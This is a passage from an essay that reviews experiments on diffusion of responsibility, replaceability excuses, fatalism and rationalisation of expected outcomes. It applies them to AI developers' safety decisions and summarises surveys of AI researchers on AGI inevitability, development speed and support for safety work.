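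Ziegler and colleagues found that beliefs about other people can cause harmful choices as well as excuse them. Before the thirteenth trade, they told some traders about an earlier session in which an average of 8.5 people had tried to make that trade, and told others about a session in which nobody had. Traders who heard about the busy session expected 7.3 others to be active, while those who heard about the quiet one expected 3.6. Of the traders who could move first, 70 per cent of those told about the busy session tried to trade, compared with 44 per cent of those told about the quiet one.

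It is less certain that these traders were thinking about replacement. Hearing that nearly everyone traded last time also makes trading seem normal, so people may have copied the crowd. When Ziegler and colleagues asked traders how likely they were to be pivotal, the answers did not match the traders' own predictions of how many others would be active, and did not predict who traded. The researchers suspect that they had asked too much of busy traders, which is plausible but hard to prove. The large difference between the markets is better evidence for the replacement explanation, because the rules of the unlimited market made people replaceable.

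Traders in every market still disapproved, on average, of cancelling a donation for a small profit, rating it at best "somewhat socially inappropriate". The ratings were no more lenient in markets where any trader could be replaced. One participant wrote that the selfishness of the others had "almost made me cry". After trading in the unlimited market, participants valued a donation about 20 cents less when deciding alone than they had before. They also overestimated how selfish their fellow participants were. Developers could make the same mistake about their rivals if they take a fast release as proof that those rivals don't care about safety.

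### Where the excuse fails

In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) ran a series of experiments to test whether people use the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will". They concluded that their data were consistent with a clear moral norm limiting the excuse's effect. An earlier version of the paper (2017) made the stronger claim that people used the excuse where there was no norm, but did not use it at all where a norm classed the selfish act as immoral. The more cautious 2023 conclusion is easier to reconcile with Ziegler and colleagues' unlimited market, where people recognised a norm and broke it anyway.

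Perhaps people follow a norm despite the excuse only when the norm is strong, and "somewhat inappropriate" is not strong enough. The excuse may also weaken the norm. Holzmann (2026) found that when people had excuses available, they thought selfish behaviour was more common and more socially acceptable, and they felt less guilty about it. If so, the excuse should influence decisions in AI companies about whether to join the race, on which respected people disagree, more than decisions about whether to falsify a test result, which almost everyone condemns.

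By contrast, *Voting and (im)moral behavior* (Hansson, Persson and Tinghög, 2022) found little sign that voting makes people more selfish. It reports three experiments with nearly 2,000 people, who could take money for themselves or leave it to charity. In the first, 21.1 per cent of students took the money when deciding alone, and 21.4 per cent voted to take it in groups of 49. In the second, people chose to take money from charities 51 per cent of the time when deciding alone and 44 per cent when voting in groups of five. In the third, each member of a group of five proposed an amount between 0 and 30 tokens, and everyone received the middle proposal. They proposed 17.2 tokens on average, compared with 16.7 for people deciding alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the two experiments that asked about it, people who thought their vote was unlikely to decide the outcome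 were no more selfish than the rest.

Hansson and colleagues see this as evidence against the idea that shared responsibility makes people selfish. It does count against a broad version, in which people feel less guilt whenever others are involved, but the rule from the mouse experiment predicts almost exactly what they found. In a majority vote, the winning option applied to everyone, so a person who voted for the charity and lost still received the money. Voting to take the money therefore changed nothing for the voter or the charity unless the vote was pivotal. Using the same symbols, voting to take is worth *p*(1 − *c*) more than voting to give, which is positive when *c* is below 1 and negative when *c* is above 1, however small *p* is. In the mouse experiment, by contrast, refusing always cost 10 euros but saved the mice only with probability *p*.

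Having little chance of affecting the outcome is therefore most likely to make people selfish when acting well requires a sacrifice whether or not it does any good. If a generous vote requires a sacrifice only when it decides the result, people can vote for what they think is right with little risk to themselves.

Economists have also disputed an earlier experiment, in which Armin Falk and Nora Szech (2013) reported that 45.9 per cent of people agreed to a mouse's death for 10 euros when deciding alone, compared with 75.9 per cent in a market. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) pointed out that people deciding alone had chosen once, while traders had ten rounds of bargaining in which to give in. In their own experiment, students in Zurich could take up to 20 francs at the cost of a 60 franc donation towards surgery for a leprosy patient. Some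 decided alone and some bargained in pairs, either once or ten times. The original difference reappeared when they compared a single decision with repeated bargaining, but they attributed it to repetition rather than the market.

Ziegler and colleagues later gave everyone four rounds and still found a difference. Over those rounds, 59 per cent of people deciding alone cancelled at least one donation for no more than its value, compared with 89 per cent of traders who could trade only one unit each. Repetition therefore seems to explain part of the effect in some markets and possibly all of it in others.

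This dispute concerns markets in general and does not affect the main result about groups of eight mice, because everyone in that experiment decided only once. It matters for engineers because they face similar decisions with each new model. If repeating a choice is enough to make people more selfish, a company's tenth release could get less care than its first even if nobody's beliefs about rivals had changed.

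### Many hands inside a company

Large organisations divide decisions among so many people that it can be hard to say who made them. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. Suppose a tester at an AI company records a worrying result, a manager summarises it in one line for the release meeting, and an executive approves the release. If the model then causes harm, all three may be telling the truth when the tester says that the manager knew, the manager says that the executive decided, and the executive says that nobody raised the alarm.

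Shared responsibility makes it difficult to assign blame afterwards, and it can also reduce care beforehand. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 90 per cent of serious flaws. Two reviewers this careful, working independently, would together miss only 1 per cent. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and catches only 65 per cent, together they miss about 12 per cent, which is more than the 10 per cent one careful reviewer would miss. If they relax less and catch 80 per cent each, together they still miss 4 per cent, four times as many as two careful reviewers would.

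Some organisations dilute responsibility on purpose. Falk and colleagues give the example of firing squads, in which several people shoot although one would be enough, and sometimes one gun holds a blank but none of the shooters knows which. This makes it easier for people to take part in an execution, because none of them can be sure they killed anyone. AI companies divide work for practical reasons, but the division may also make it easier for people to take part in something they have doubts about.

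Other people may also hold a replaceable person less responsible. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) propose in *If not me, then who?* that observers judge responsibility by imagining someone else in the person's place and asking whether the outcome would have changed. Their model predicts that people assign more blame to someone who would have been harder to replace. If colleagues judge one another this way, an easily replaced engineer will face less disapproval for going along with a bad decision, as well as feeling less guilt about it.

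The psychologist Albert Bandura treated diffusion of responsibility as one form of moral disengagement, his term for the ways people with ordinary moral standards avoid applying them to their own behaviour. People may also tell themselves that the harm they do serves a worthy purpose, describe it in bland technical language, compare it with something worse, or play down its effects. They may say that they were only following orders, or that the victims deserved it or hardly count as people.

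Several items on Bandura's list have obvious counterparts in AI. "Better us than them" compares one's own conduct with something worse, and a promise to cure diseases offers a worthy purpose. That doesn't make either claim false. An observer can't use the list to tell an excuse from a good reason, because people use the same words for both. A better test is whether people who give a reason also do what it would require of them if they meant it. For example, a developer that claims to be safer than its rivals should be spending enough on safety to make that true.

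Falk and colleagues recommend that organisations give their members individual responsibility. This would fit the difference between their lone participants and their groups, but making it clear who did what may not be enough. In *Changes of Causal Attribution by a Co-actor in Situations of Obvious Causality*, Hayashida, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) had participants press a key that they believed could take money from a stranger, sometimes alone and sometimes together with the experimenter. When the loss was large, participants judged the gap between pressing the key and hearing the result to be shorter if they had acted alone. Psychologists often interpret a shorter gap as a stronger sense of having caused the result. Participants therefore seemed to feel less like the cause when they acted jointly, even though the experimenter's part was obvious. This is weak evidence because it comes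 from 19 people judging fractions of a second, but it suggests that companies may need to give a decision to one person and not merely record who took part.

Making one person solely responsible for a release can also be dangerous, because someone who will take all the blame if it goes badly has a reason to hide worrying results or look less hard for them. A company would therefore need to protect that person when they report bad news.

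### From students to engineers

None of these experiments studied people who build AI. The participants were mostly students or online volunteers who acted anonymously, and few could talk to the others whose choices mattered. Engineers know their colleagues, can persuade them and may work with them for years. These relationships could protect against the excuse, because several engineers who object together are much more likely to change the outcome than one who objects alone. They could also make objecting harder, because an engineer may have to keep working with people who resent the objection.

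Many AI developers also see the harm differently from how the participants saw it. Everyone in the mouse experiment knew that agreeing could kill mice, and nobody could think that killing them would benefit the world. An engineer who expects AI to do far more good than harm doesn't need an excuse to build it. The experiments apply to developers who have serious doubts but carry on, and only interviews or surveys can show how many there are.

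The difference in stakes is harder to interpret because salaries at frontier companies are vastly larger than 10 euros, but so is the possible harm, and the rule depends on how the two compare. Suppose an engineer thinks quitting has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a disaster that would kill all eight billion people. Quitting would then save 8,000 lives in expectation. An engineer who weighed consequences this way would stay only if the salary and any good the work might do mattered more than 8,000 lives. A small chance of being pivotal is a much poorer excuse for risking extinction than for killing mice. To justify staying, the engineer would have to believe the chance was practically zero or that staying made everyone safer.

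But few people reason like this. It is hard to feel that 8,000 deaths are thousands of times worse than one, and a one-in-a-million chance feels much like no chance. Engineers may therefore behave more like the students than the arithmetic implies they should.

The results carry over best to decisions inside companies, where one person is more likely to change the outcome and people can see what they would lose by acting well. If Brandt, the engineer who stopped arguing for longer tests, would lose nothing by objecting at the release meeting, then Brandt is in the position of the voters in Hansson and colleagues' experiments, and a small chance of success is no reason to keep quiet. If people who object lose bonuses or promotions even when they fail, Brandt is closer to someone giving up 10 euros for mice that will probably die anyway. Brandt's manager can do little about the number of rival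 companies, but can stop punishing people who ask for another two weeks of testing.

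## Experiments on giving up and on coming to approve what seems certain

Brandt might keep quiet at the release meeting even if nobody punished objections. Someone who thinks a disaster will happen with or without longer tests has little reason to ask for them. Belief in inevitability could also change what people want, so that an engineer who once dreaded AGI starts to look forward to it and want it sooner. Psychologists and economists have studied both reactions in people facing a disease, an election or a new law, but not in AI developers.

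### Giving up on precautions

*Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues, 2020) reports an online experiment with 3,610 people in Britain and the United States, run in late March 2020, days after Britain went into lockdown. One randomly chosen group read that a person with the virus infects two others on average, another read that the figure is five, and a control group read neither. Both messages were honest, because published estimates at the time ranged from one to six.

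Most participants thought the virus was far more infectious than any expert did. The control group's average answer was 29 people, compared with 21 among those who had read the lower figure and 26 among those who had read the higher one.

Participants then said how likely they were to take three precautions, over the next week and in two months' time. Of those who had read the lower figure, 93.7 per cent expected still to be avoiding people at high risk in two months. The share was about 2.5 percentage points smaller among those who had read the higher figure. Willingness to wash hands frequently was 1.3 points lower in that group, compared with 98.4 per cent in the other. Willingness to work from home was lower too, but chance could easily explain this. The main result comes from dividing each difference by the five-person gap in beliefs. For every extra person they thought a carrier would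 infect, participants became 0.5 points less willing to avoid high-risk people and 0.26 points less willing to wash their hands. Akesson and colleagues call this the fatalism effect.

The experiment assigned the figures at random, so it could test whether the belief caused the unwillingness. An ordinary survey couldn't have ruled out that people who disliked staying at home had decided the virus was unstoppable as an excuse. Both groups read about infectiousness, so being reminded of the virus can't by itself explain the difference between them.

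The calculation assumes that the messages affected precautions only by changing beliefs about infectiousness. The messages barely changed how deadly people thought the virus was, which supports the assumption. But people who read the higher figure also became less optimistic about their own future. Akesson and colleagues take this as a sign that participants understood the message. It could also mean that low spirits, rather than beliefs about infectiousness, made them less willing to take precautions.

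All six comparisons pointed towards fatalism, but only three showed differences large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The experiment also measured what people said they would do, and Akesson and colleagues say the finding needs replication. It is decent evidence that some people react this way, but it doesn't reliably show how strongly they react.

### Why more danger can mean less care

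Akesson and colleagues offer a model in which giving up is a reasonable response to what people believe. Let *p* be the chance that a careful person catches the virus anyway, for instance while buying food, and let *q* be the separate chance of catching it from friends by socialising. Someone who socialises catches it with probability *p* + *q* − *pq*. Staying away from friends therefore lowers the risk by

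*q* × (1 − *p*).

News that the virus is more infectious raises both *q*, which makes care more valuable, and *p*, which makes care less valuable. The table shows what happens when both rise.

| Risk for a careful person (*p*) | Separate risk from friends (*q*) | Risk for someone who socialises | What care prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 28% | 18 points |
| 40% | 50% | 70% | 30 points |
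| 70% | 80% | 94% | 24 points |
| 90% | 100% | 100% | 10 points |

As alarm grows, care becomes more worthwhile at first, then less. More danger reduces care when *p* + *φq* is greater than 1, where *φ* is how fast *p* rises compared with *q*. If they rise at the same rate, more danger can reduce care only among people who think they have at least a 75 per cent chance of catching the virus if they socialise.

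The same expression gives the value of a company's precautions when it has a dangerous rival, where *p* is the chance that the rival causes a disaster. It implies that developers should react differently to different kinds of bad news. Evidence that all advanced AI is more dangerous than they thought raises both *p* and *q*, and may well make them more careful. Evidence that a rival is reckless raises only *p*, so it always weakens the case for their own precautions, however low the risk was at first.

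Akesson and colleagues asked participants about infectiousness, not about these two chances, so the model remains one possible explanation. If the model is right, people who started with the highest estimates should have shown the strongest effect. The researchers split the sample by starting estimate, but the groups were too small to show whether this happened.

A field experiment in Malawi did find that pattern. In *Scared Straight or Scared to Death?*, Kerwin (2022) told randomly chosen people the true average risk of catching HIV, which is low. On average they then had slightly more sex, as one would expect if fear had been making them careful, but those who had started with high estimates of the risk had much less. Kerwin's explanation is that people who think sex is extremely risky assume they are probably infected already, and so have little to gain from being careful. In an earlier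 version of the paper, Kerwin (2018) estimated that a 1 per cent rise in perceived risk reduced risk-taking by 2.3 per cent among people with the lowest initial estimates and increased it by 2.9 per cent among those with the highest.

This is better evidence than the pandemic experiment because it concerns sexual activity and not just intentions, and because the reversal appears where the theory predicts. It suggests that alarm about AI would make most developers more careful, and that the main worry is those who consider a catastrophe nearly certain. A developer who thinks that dangerous capabilities have already spread irreversibly is in much the same position as someone who assumes they have HIV.

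### Alarm about the climate

Climate researchers have tested the effects of alarm on a far larger scale. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, compared eleven ways of encouraging climate action among 59,440 people in 63 countries. One, which aimed to stir up negative emotions, raised willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1 per cent, more than any other approach. But it also seemed to reduce effort on a tedious task that involved finding certain numbers on a page. Each page participants completed paid for a real tree. Among people with low or moderate belief in climate change, the approach reduced support for climate policies.

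Alarm encouraged an action that takes a second, but it may have discouraged tree planting, which takes work. Fatalism could explain this, but so could tiredness, because the approaches that seemed to reduce tree planting also took the longest. Some of the reductions remained after Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time.

Alarming messages can also fail because people distrust them. O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026), in *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, asked 521 British adults to rate headlines for manipulativeness on a scale from 1 to 7. In the group that had received no warning about doom-laden headlines, these scored 4.40 on average and ordinary climate headlines scored 3.31. People who found the doom-laden headlines more manipulative also intended to do less for the climate. This is only a correlation, and people who care little about the climate may be quicker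 to see manipulation. Someone who ignores a message because it sounds exaggerated has not given up, and may think the problem is manageable.

*Negative Affect, Fatalism, and Perceived Institutional Betrayal* describes an American experiment by Hayes and Clerk in which a message that the COVID pandemic was unstoppable made people more fatalistic, while a message about how well people were coping together made them less so. The more fatalistic participants were less willing to support measures against the virus, according to *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support*. This link is weaker causal evidence than the effect of the messages, because the researchers assigned the messages at random but could not assign the beliefs. The experiment suggests that fatalism is partly a response to what people hear, so a company whose leaders keep calling disaster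 unavoidable may be spreading fatalism.

### Coming to like what is coming

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Psychologists use "sweet lemons" for the opposite reaction, in which people find merits in something unpleasant that they expect to get. *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) looked for both reactions in the week before the American presidential election of November 2000.

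Researchers gave 288 people in an airport, a shopping mall and a university a short questionnaire that began with an expert forecast of the 2000 US presidential election. The forecast came in five versions, ranging from a comfortable win for Al Gore to an equally comfortable win for George W. Bush. Participants then rated how desirable each man's victory would be, on a scale from 1 to 9. Republicans rated each candidate higher when he seemed likelier to win. Democrats did the same for Gore, but the pattern was less clear in their ratings of Bush. People who supported neither party showed no such pattern.

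The forecast also told people how popular each candidate was, so they may have followed the crowd. Kay and colleagues removed this problem in a second experiment, in which 203 Stanford students read that the university's trustees saw a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of a change in tuition fees. The change was a rise or a cut, and either very large or very small. Students rated a very large change as more desirable when it seemed more likely, even when it was a rise. Likelihood did not affect their ratings of very small changes.

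In both experiments, people adjusted their opinions only when the outcome mattered to them. If the same is true of AI, its developers should be more prone to adjusting their opinions than the public. But the size of the effect is uncertain, because only about 17 students read each version of the statement about fees. The students also still disliked the higher fees, though less than before. This is evidence that expecting something softens opposition to it, but it falls far short of showing that opponents become enthusiastic.

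Real events seem to have a similar effect. In *Inaugurating Rationalization*, the psychologist Kristin Laurin (2018) surveyed people shortly before and after three changes took effect. San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favorably once it had begun, but the samples were tiny, with 29 people surveyed before the ban and 50 after it, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*. After a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios in Ontario, smokers recalled having smoked less in those places than they had reported before it. Smokers who answered the second survey just before the ban showed no such change.

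The largest of the three studies followed 621 Americans through Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. In the three days after it, nearly twice as many participants had become more positive about his presidency as had become more negative. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, the pattern held even among people who had preferred another candidate or thought he performed badly at the ceremony. The shift seemed to happen because the presidency had come to feel more real.

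People had known for weeks that Trump would take office, yet opinions still changed when he did. Expecting an outcome therefore seems to have less effect than living with it. Developers may find it easier to accept the AI systems they already use every day than an AGI that is only forecast. Laurin also suggests a link between approval and giving up. *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, from the same organisation, quotes her as saying that when something becomes real, people may feel less able to change it and more able to adjust their own response.

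People reacted differently to the next change of president. Grant, Flores and colleagues surveyed 1,236 people in the two weeks after the November 2020 election, some before news organisations declared Joe Biden the winner and some afterwards. Democrats came to see the election as more legitimate, but Republicans came to see it as less so, as Dolan (2022) reports in *Cognitive dissonance might help explain why Republicans lost faith*. This does not directly contradict the study of Trump's inauguration, because judging an election illegitimate is different from disliking its winner. But it shows that losers can respond to an unwelcome result by rejecting the process that produced it.

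A failed replication has also made one of the theories behind these studies less secure. Kay and colleagues drew partly on cognitive dissonance, the idea that people change their attitudes to escape the discomfort of holding conflicting ones. In a classic test, people argue for something they disagree with and then come to agree with it more. *When replication fails* (2024) discusses the failure of the largest attempt by several laboratories to repeat that result. This failure does not refute the findings about elections and fees, which used another method.

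### Resisting what might still fail

People sometimes want a thing more when someone tries to take it away. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that the response depends on whether the loss is certain. They had 76 students read that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. Some read nothing more, some read that the government would definitely lower the limits, and others read that it would do so if a majority of officials voted in favour, which was likely.

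Compared with students who read only the experts' view, students liked the new limits more if they thought the limits were certain and less if they thought they were only likely. The two effects were about equally strong among frequent drivers. Students who rarely drove showed neither effect.

Laurin and colleagues then repeated the test with 258 Americans and a ban on using a phone while driving. When the ban was certain, participants cared less about being able to use their phones. When it had even a small chance of failing, they cared more, and a reasonable chance of failure had much the same effect. None of this happened when the ban applied to India, so participants were not just inferring from the wording whether the ban was a good idea. With about 32 people in each of the eight groups, the result is suggestive and worth repeating with a much larger sample.

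These results partly conflict with the Stanford experiment, where students became less opposed to a fee rise that had an 80 per cent chance of happening. This may be because a ban removes a freedom people already use, whereas a fee rise only costs them money. If so, people are more likely to resist limits on AI than AI itself. An engineer might object bitterly to a proposed cap on training runs while it could still fail in Congress, then find it tolerable once it became law. Developers' lobbying against a proposed rule would then be a poor guide to how they would behave under it.

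### Telling the reactions apart

Giving up and coming to approve of AGI would both make an AI company less cautious, but in different ways. An engineer who has given up stops asking for longer tests but has no particular wish to release the model early. One who has come to approve of AGI may keep working hard on safety while arguing for an earlier release. Evidence that a safeguard works might motivate the first engineer again, while the second might reconsider on learning that AGI is less certain than it seemed.

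Asking developers only whether AGI is inevitable and whether they favour speed would not distinguish these reactions or show which opinion came first. People often expect what they want. Kay and colleagues cite a study of the 1980 American election in which expecting a candidate to win and preferring that candidate correlated at about 0.5. Voters may have come to like the probable winner, or their preference may have led them to expect their favourite to win.

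Researchers could avoid this problem by changing beliefs at random, as the experiments did. Honest forecasts for AGI differ widely, so researchers could show some developers an early published forecast and others a late one. Separately, they could show some developers a high estimate of the danger from other companies' systems and others a low one. They would then ask everyone the same questions. The forecast should affect approval, while the estimate of danger, which developers can't control, should affect giving up.

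| Question | Answer from someone who is giving up | Answer from someone who is coming to approve |
|---|---|---|
| How good or bad would AGI be? | As bad as before, or worse | Better than before |
| How fast should your company move? | No change | Faster |
| How much would an extra month of testing lower the risk? | Less than before | No change |
| Would you give up an afternoon to check test results? | Less willing | As willing, unless the danger now seems smaller |

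Resistance would show up as a lower opinion of AGI and a wish to slow down. The answers would also have to distinguish between kinds of pessimist. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which features of people's beliefs about the end of the world predicted whether they wanted to prevent or ignore global hazards, including those from AI.

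The request for an afternoon of checking should be real, because the climate experiment suggests that people can be keen to spread a message and still unwilling to do dull work. The survey would also need about 1,700 developers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop as small as the one in willingness to avoid high-risk people. If researchers could recruit only a few hundred, they would do better to ask for estimates on a fine scale than for a yes or no, though they could still easily miss an effect that small.

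## Surveys of AI researchers

Researchers have not yet tried these experiments on AI developers, but they have surveyed thousands of AI researchers about AGI. A team at University College London (UCL) ran one such survey in the summer of 2024. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51 per cent of 4,260 researchers agreed or strongly agreed that "artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable", while 24 per cent disagreed and 25 per cent chose neither.

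The team recruited respondents by writing to people who had posted work on AI to an online archive of research papers between January 2020 and February 2024. The respondents worked in 92 countries, with a quarter based in the United States, and three-quarters said their jobs mostly involved AI. The first report on the results, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), lists "a sense of technological inevitability in AI research" among its findings. That fairly describes the largest group, but nearly half of the researchers did not share this sense.

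### Wanting speed and fearing disaster

Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely than the rest to agree that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". In the whole sample, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, 29 per cent agreed with that statement and about 40 per cent disagreed. Since 51 per cent of the sample thought AGI inevitable, at most 57 per cent of that group could have agreed, even if everyone who agreed belonged to it. At least four in ten of those who thought AGI inevitable therefore did not agree.

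This link could arise because people come to approve of what they think is certain, as Kay and colleagues' students did with tuition fees. It could also arise because enthusiasm for AI leads people both to predict AGI and to want it soon. Tech Brew reports that believers were more likely to think that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, which is an ordinary reason to want the benefits early. The questionnaire format may have strengthened the link too, since some people tend to agree with almost any statement. The statement about speed also concerned AI in general, so a researcher who wants better cancer scans as soon as possible could agree with it while dreading AGI.

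The team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers by hand. About 5 per cent of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of those who disagreed. If both groups were equally likely to answer, those shares represent roughly 95 and 9 people. Hype was the top worry for 2 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second.

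Believers in inevitability mentioned catastrophe more often than disbelievers, which suggests that the belief did not make researchers indifferent to danger. The likeliest explanation is that people who doubt AGI will ever arrive have little reason to fear it. Still, the same belief goes with both a greater wish for speed and a greater fear of disaster. O'Donovan and colleagues do not say whether the same people felt both. Some may have, since in another survey that they summarise, 41 per cent of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in the technology.

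Far more researchers worried about the people who use AI. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. O’Donovan and colleagues see some evidence in these answers of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for the research and society for how people use it. A developer who thinks this way can feel blameless without believing that anything is inevitable.

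Yet two thirds of all respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should answer for the systems' real-world effects, so at least a third of those who thought AGI inevitable must have agreed. These respondents did not think inevitability excused AI's creators in general. They may still have thought it excused them personally, since most respondents worked in universities and many probably pictured a technology company when they read "the people who create AI systems".

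### How much the 51 per cent can bear

O'Donovan and colleagues did not define AGI, and they warn that the answers depend on what each person took it to mean. An older survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, shows how much a definition can matter. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, but Grace and colleagues do not know what accounts for the gap of almost seventy years. With no definition at all, researchers who agreed that AGI is inevitable could have been picturing something as modest as a better chatbot, while those who disagreed had in mind a machine that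 surpasses everyone at everything.

The statement also included no date for AGI, so someone who expects it in 2150 could agree, as could someone who thinks today's methods won't lead to it. In a survey of 475 members of a leading AI society, which O'Donovan and colleagues also summarise, 76 per cent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This doesn't contradict the UCL result, because researchers may expect another method to succeed eventually.

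The team invited 99,516 researchers, of whom 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The paper's response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started. Only 5.3 per cent finished, and the 4,260 people in the analysis are 4.3 per cent of those invited. O'Donovan and colleagues assume that people interested in such questions were more likely to reply. If researchers who think AGI is inevitable were twice as likely to take part as everyone else, the true share who think so would be about a third, and if they were half as likely, it would be about two-thirds. Nothing suggests a bias of either size, but the sample can't rule one out.

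Some 77 per cent of the survey's respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the other 23 per cent in industry or government. The paper compares sectors on several questions, but not on inevitability. Researchers in firms were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. However, Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that about 3 per cent of researchers in both academia and industry named existential risk as their main worry. Neither comparison separates the few companies that build frontier AI from other firms that employ AI researchers.

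The answers are also more than two years old. Tech Brew notes that the team collected them before there were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Researchers who have since watched AI prove famous conjectures may well be more inclined to call AGI inevitable, but nobody seems to have asked them about the same statement again.

### Speed when everyone slows down

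In a survey run by AI Impacts, Grace and colleagues received responses from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences or journals. They asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and told them to assume that "any change in speed affects all projects equally".

| Preferred rate of progress | Share of respondents |
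|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

The instruction lets respondents set aside the race between companies. A researcher who would like everyone to slow down, but thinks it pointless for one company to do so alone, can answer "slower". About a third of respondents preferred a slower pace on these terms. The UCL statement about speed had no such condition, so a researcher could have agreed with it out of enthusiasm or out of fear of a rival. Asking the same people both questions would show how much of their wish for speed comes from the race. If many chose "slower" when everyone would slow down, but "faster" for their own company acting alone, their expectations of rivals would be the likely reason.

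Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 experts when "we" should build AGI, defined as AI that outperforms the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. The four options ranged from never to as fast as possible, and the experts showed little agreement. About 36 per cent of those from industry preferred rapid development, but this was only a handful of people, because only 16 per cent of the sample came from industry.

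Field's results suggest why some researchers want AGI early. Experts who wanted it soon tended to agree that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, rating the statement an average of 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who thought nobody should ever build AGI rated it 1.8. The first group's view looks much more like confidence than resignation. People who want speed because they think AI is easy to control would need different persuasion from those who want it because they think the race is lost, but a survey that covers only speed would group them together.

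### Support for safety work

Large majorities of AI researchers want more work on safety. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, reports a 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at two leading conferences, 17 per cent of those contacted. Of these, 68 per cent wanted AI safety to have a higher priority. Surveys by AI Impacts found the same view among 49 per cent of respondents in 2016, 68 per cent in 2022 and 70 per cent in 2023. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues defined safety more broadly, to include making systems robust and trustworthy. If the difference in definitions had little effect, most of the rise came before 2019, well before ChatGPT drew public attention to AI.

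In Field's sample, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17 per cent agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. The industry respondents, of whom there were very few, disagreed with the second statement more strongly than the academics did.

Someone who thinks that AI will turn out badly whatever anyone does has no reason to ask for more safety research, so these majorities are decent evidence that few AI researchers are fatalistic in that sense. They are weaker evidence of what the same people would give up for safety. Grace and colleagues asked how much *society* should prioritise safety research, and a respondent can answer "much more" without giving up any of their own work or falling behind competitors.

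Another question, closer to the respondents' own work, described a problem set out by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that an advanced AI may follow people's instructions to the letter and still not do what they meant. In 2023, 54 per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Some may have thought the effort futile, which would be a mild kind of fatalism. Others may have thought the problem too far off, or too hard to make much progress on yet.

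Zhang and colleagues asked how important it was for companies and governments to carefully manage each issue on a list. Researchers gave competition between the United States and China the lowest rating, 1.8 out of 3, while the American public gave it 2.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the researchers may have considered the risks real but doubted that careful management would help. If so, this is a rare sign of fatalism about the race itself. They also say that the question's wording could equally explain the low rating.

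The same survey has the closest thing to a question about personal action. Researchers who objected to colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons said what they would do if their own organisation took up such work. Of these objectors, three-quarters said they would avoid the project, 42 per cent would resign or threaten to (31 per cent of all researchers asked), and fewer than 1 per cent would do nothing. Far fewer researchers objected to work on military logistics, and 7.5 per cent of those who did would do nothing.

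Almost none of these researchers expected to accept weapons work without protest. That is encouraging, but saying you would resign is easier than resigning, and university researchers, who made up much of the sample, rarely face that choice. The answers also don't show that the researchers thought they could stop the work. Like George in Williams's example, they may have wanted to avoid taking part even if someone else took their place.

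### What nobody has measured

Only one of the five things that people may mean by "it's inevitable anyway" has a survey question of its own.

| Meaning | Closest question | What the question leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Someone will build it at some time | O’Donovan and colleagues: is AGI inevitable? | A definition of AGI |
| Someone will build it soon, whatever my company does | Grace and colleagues: when will machines outdo people at every task? | Whether one company's choices would change the date |
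| My own part makes no difference | Zhang and colleagues: what would you do if your employer worked on weapons? | Whether the respondent expects the action to work |
| It will turn out badly whatever anyone does | Grace and colleagues: how likely is an extremely bad outcome? | Whether safety work would change the likelihood |
| I have stopped trying | Zhang and colleagues: the option of doing nothing about weapons work | Anything the respondent has actually given up |

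Surveys have measured, imprecisely, whether AI researchers believe advanced AI will eventually arrive, and have collected many forecasts of when. None of these surveys measured whether respondents think that rivals would continue if their own company stopped, that their own work makes no difference, or that safety work can't reduce the danger. They also didn't record whether anyone had stopped trying to reduce it.

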